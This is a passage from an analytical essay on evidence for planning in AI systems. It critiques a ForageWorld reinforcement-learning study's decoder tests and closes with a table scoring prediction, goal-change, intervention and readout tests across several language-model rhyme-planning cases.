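The foraging study is closer to the rat experiments. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, a 2025 paper from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues trained model-free agents in a simulated world called ForageWorld. Each arena is a grid of 96 by 96 squares, and the agent sees only the 9-by-11 area around it. It has to find cows and water, sleep, and avoid predators, and it earns reward for keeping its health, food, water and energy above half. Its memory is a recurrent network of 512 units.

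In a new arena, trained agents explored in widening loops and later returned directly to places where they had found food. They preferred places with more cows, fewer predator encounters and more recent visits. We would expect a planner to behave like this, but an agent that had learned how to value remembered places might do the same.

The researchers also ran a version of the prediction test. They froze the agents' weights and trained linear decoders on an agent's current activations to predict its position at various past and future times. The decoders beat a baseline based on the agent's average displacement for positions up to 50 to 100 steps ahead. They could also decode past positions over a similar range.

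The baseline is too weak for this result to show planning. An agent that keeps walking in one direction is easy to predict from its position and recent direction. The agent also spent about a quarter of its time asleep, when it could not move.

A further reason for doubt is that the decoders beat the baseline only when the agents had also been trained to report their current position relative to where they started. The decoders may therefore have extrapolated from an accurate representation of the current position. Agents trained without this extra task did worse in large arenas but not in small ones, so they could apparently forage in small arenas without a future path that a linear decoder could read.

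Simmons-Edler and colleagues did not run the other three tests. Removing a training task produces a different agent, so it is not an intervention on a decoded path. An experimenter could run the goal-change test by moving the cows while the agent watches. The intervention test would be harder because some units encode both past and future positions, so editing the future positions could disturb the agent's record of where it has been.

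### Scores

In the table, "partial" means that researchers ran only part of the test or ran it without an important baseline. The rhyme scores refer to what the model represents at the line break.

| Case | Prediction test | Goal-change test | Intervention test | Readout test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, rhymes | Partial | Not run | Passes | Partial |
| Gemma 3 27B, rhymes | Partial | Not run | Passes | Partial |
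| Gemma 2 9B, rhymes | Not run | Not run | Passes | Passes in four examples |
| Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, rhymes | Partial | Not run | Fails | Not run |
| Gemma 2 2B, carrot couplet | Not run | Not run | Fails | Not run |
| Qwen3 14B, "an accountant" | Not run | Not run | Passes | Passes |
| Written reasoning in *Why2Speak* | Not run | Not run | Partial: modest effect | Not run |
| ForageWorld agents | Partial | Not run | Not run | Not run |
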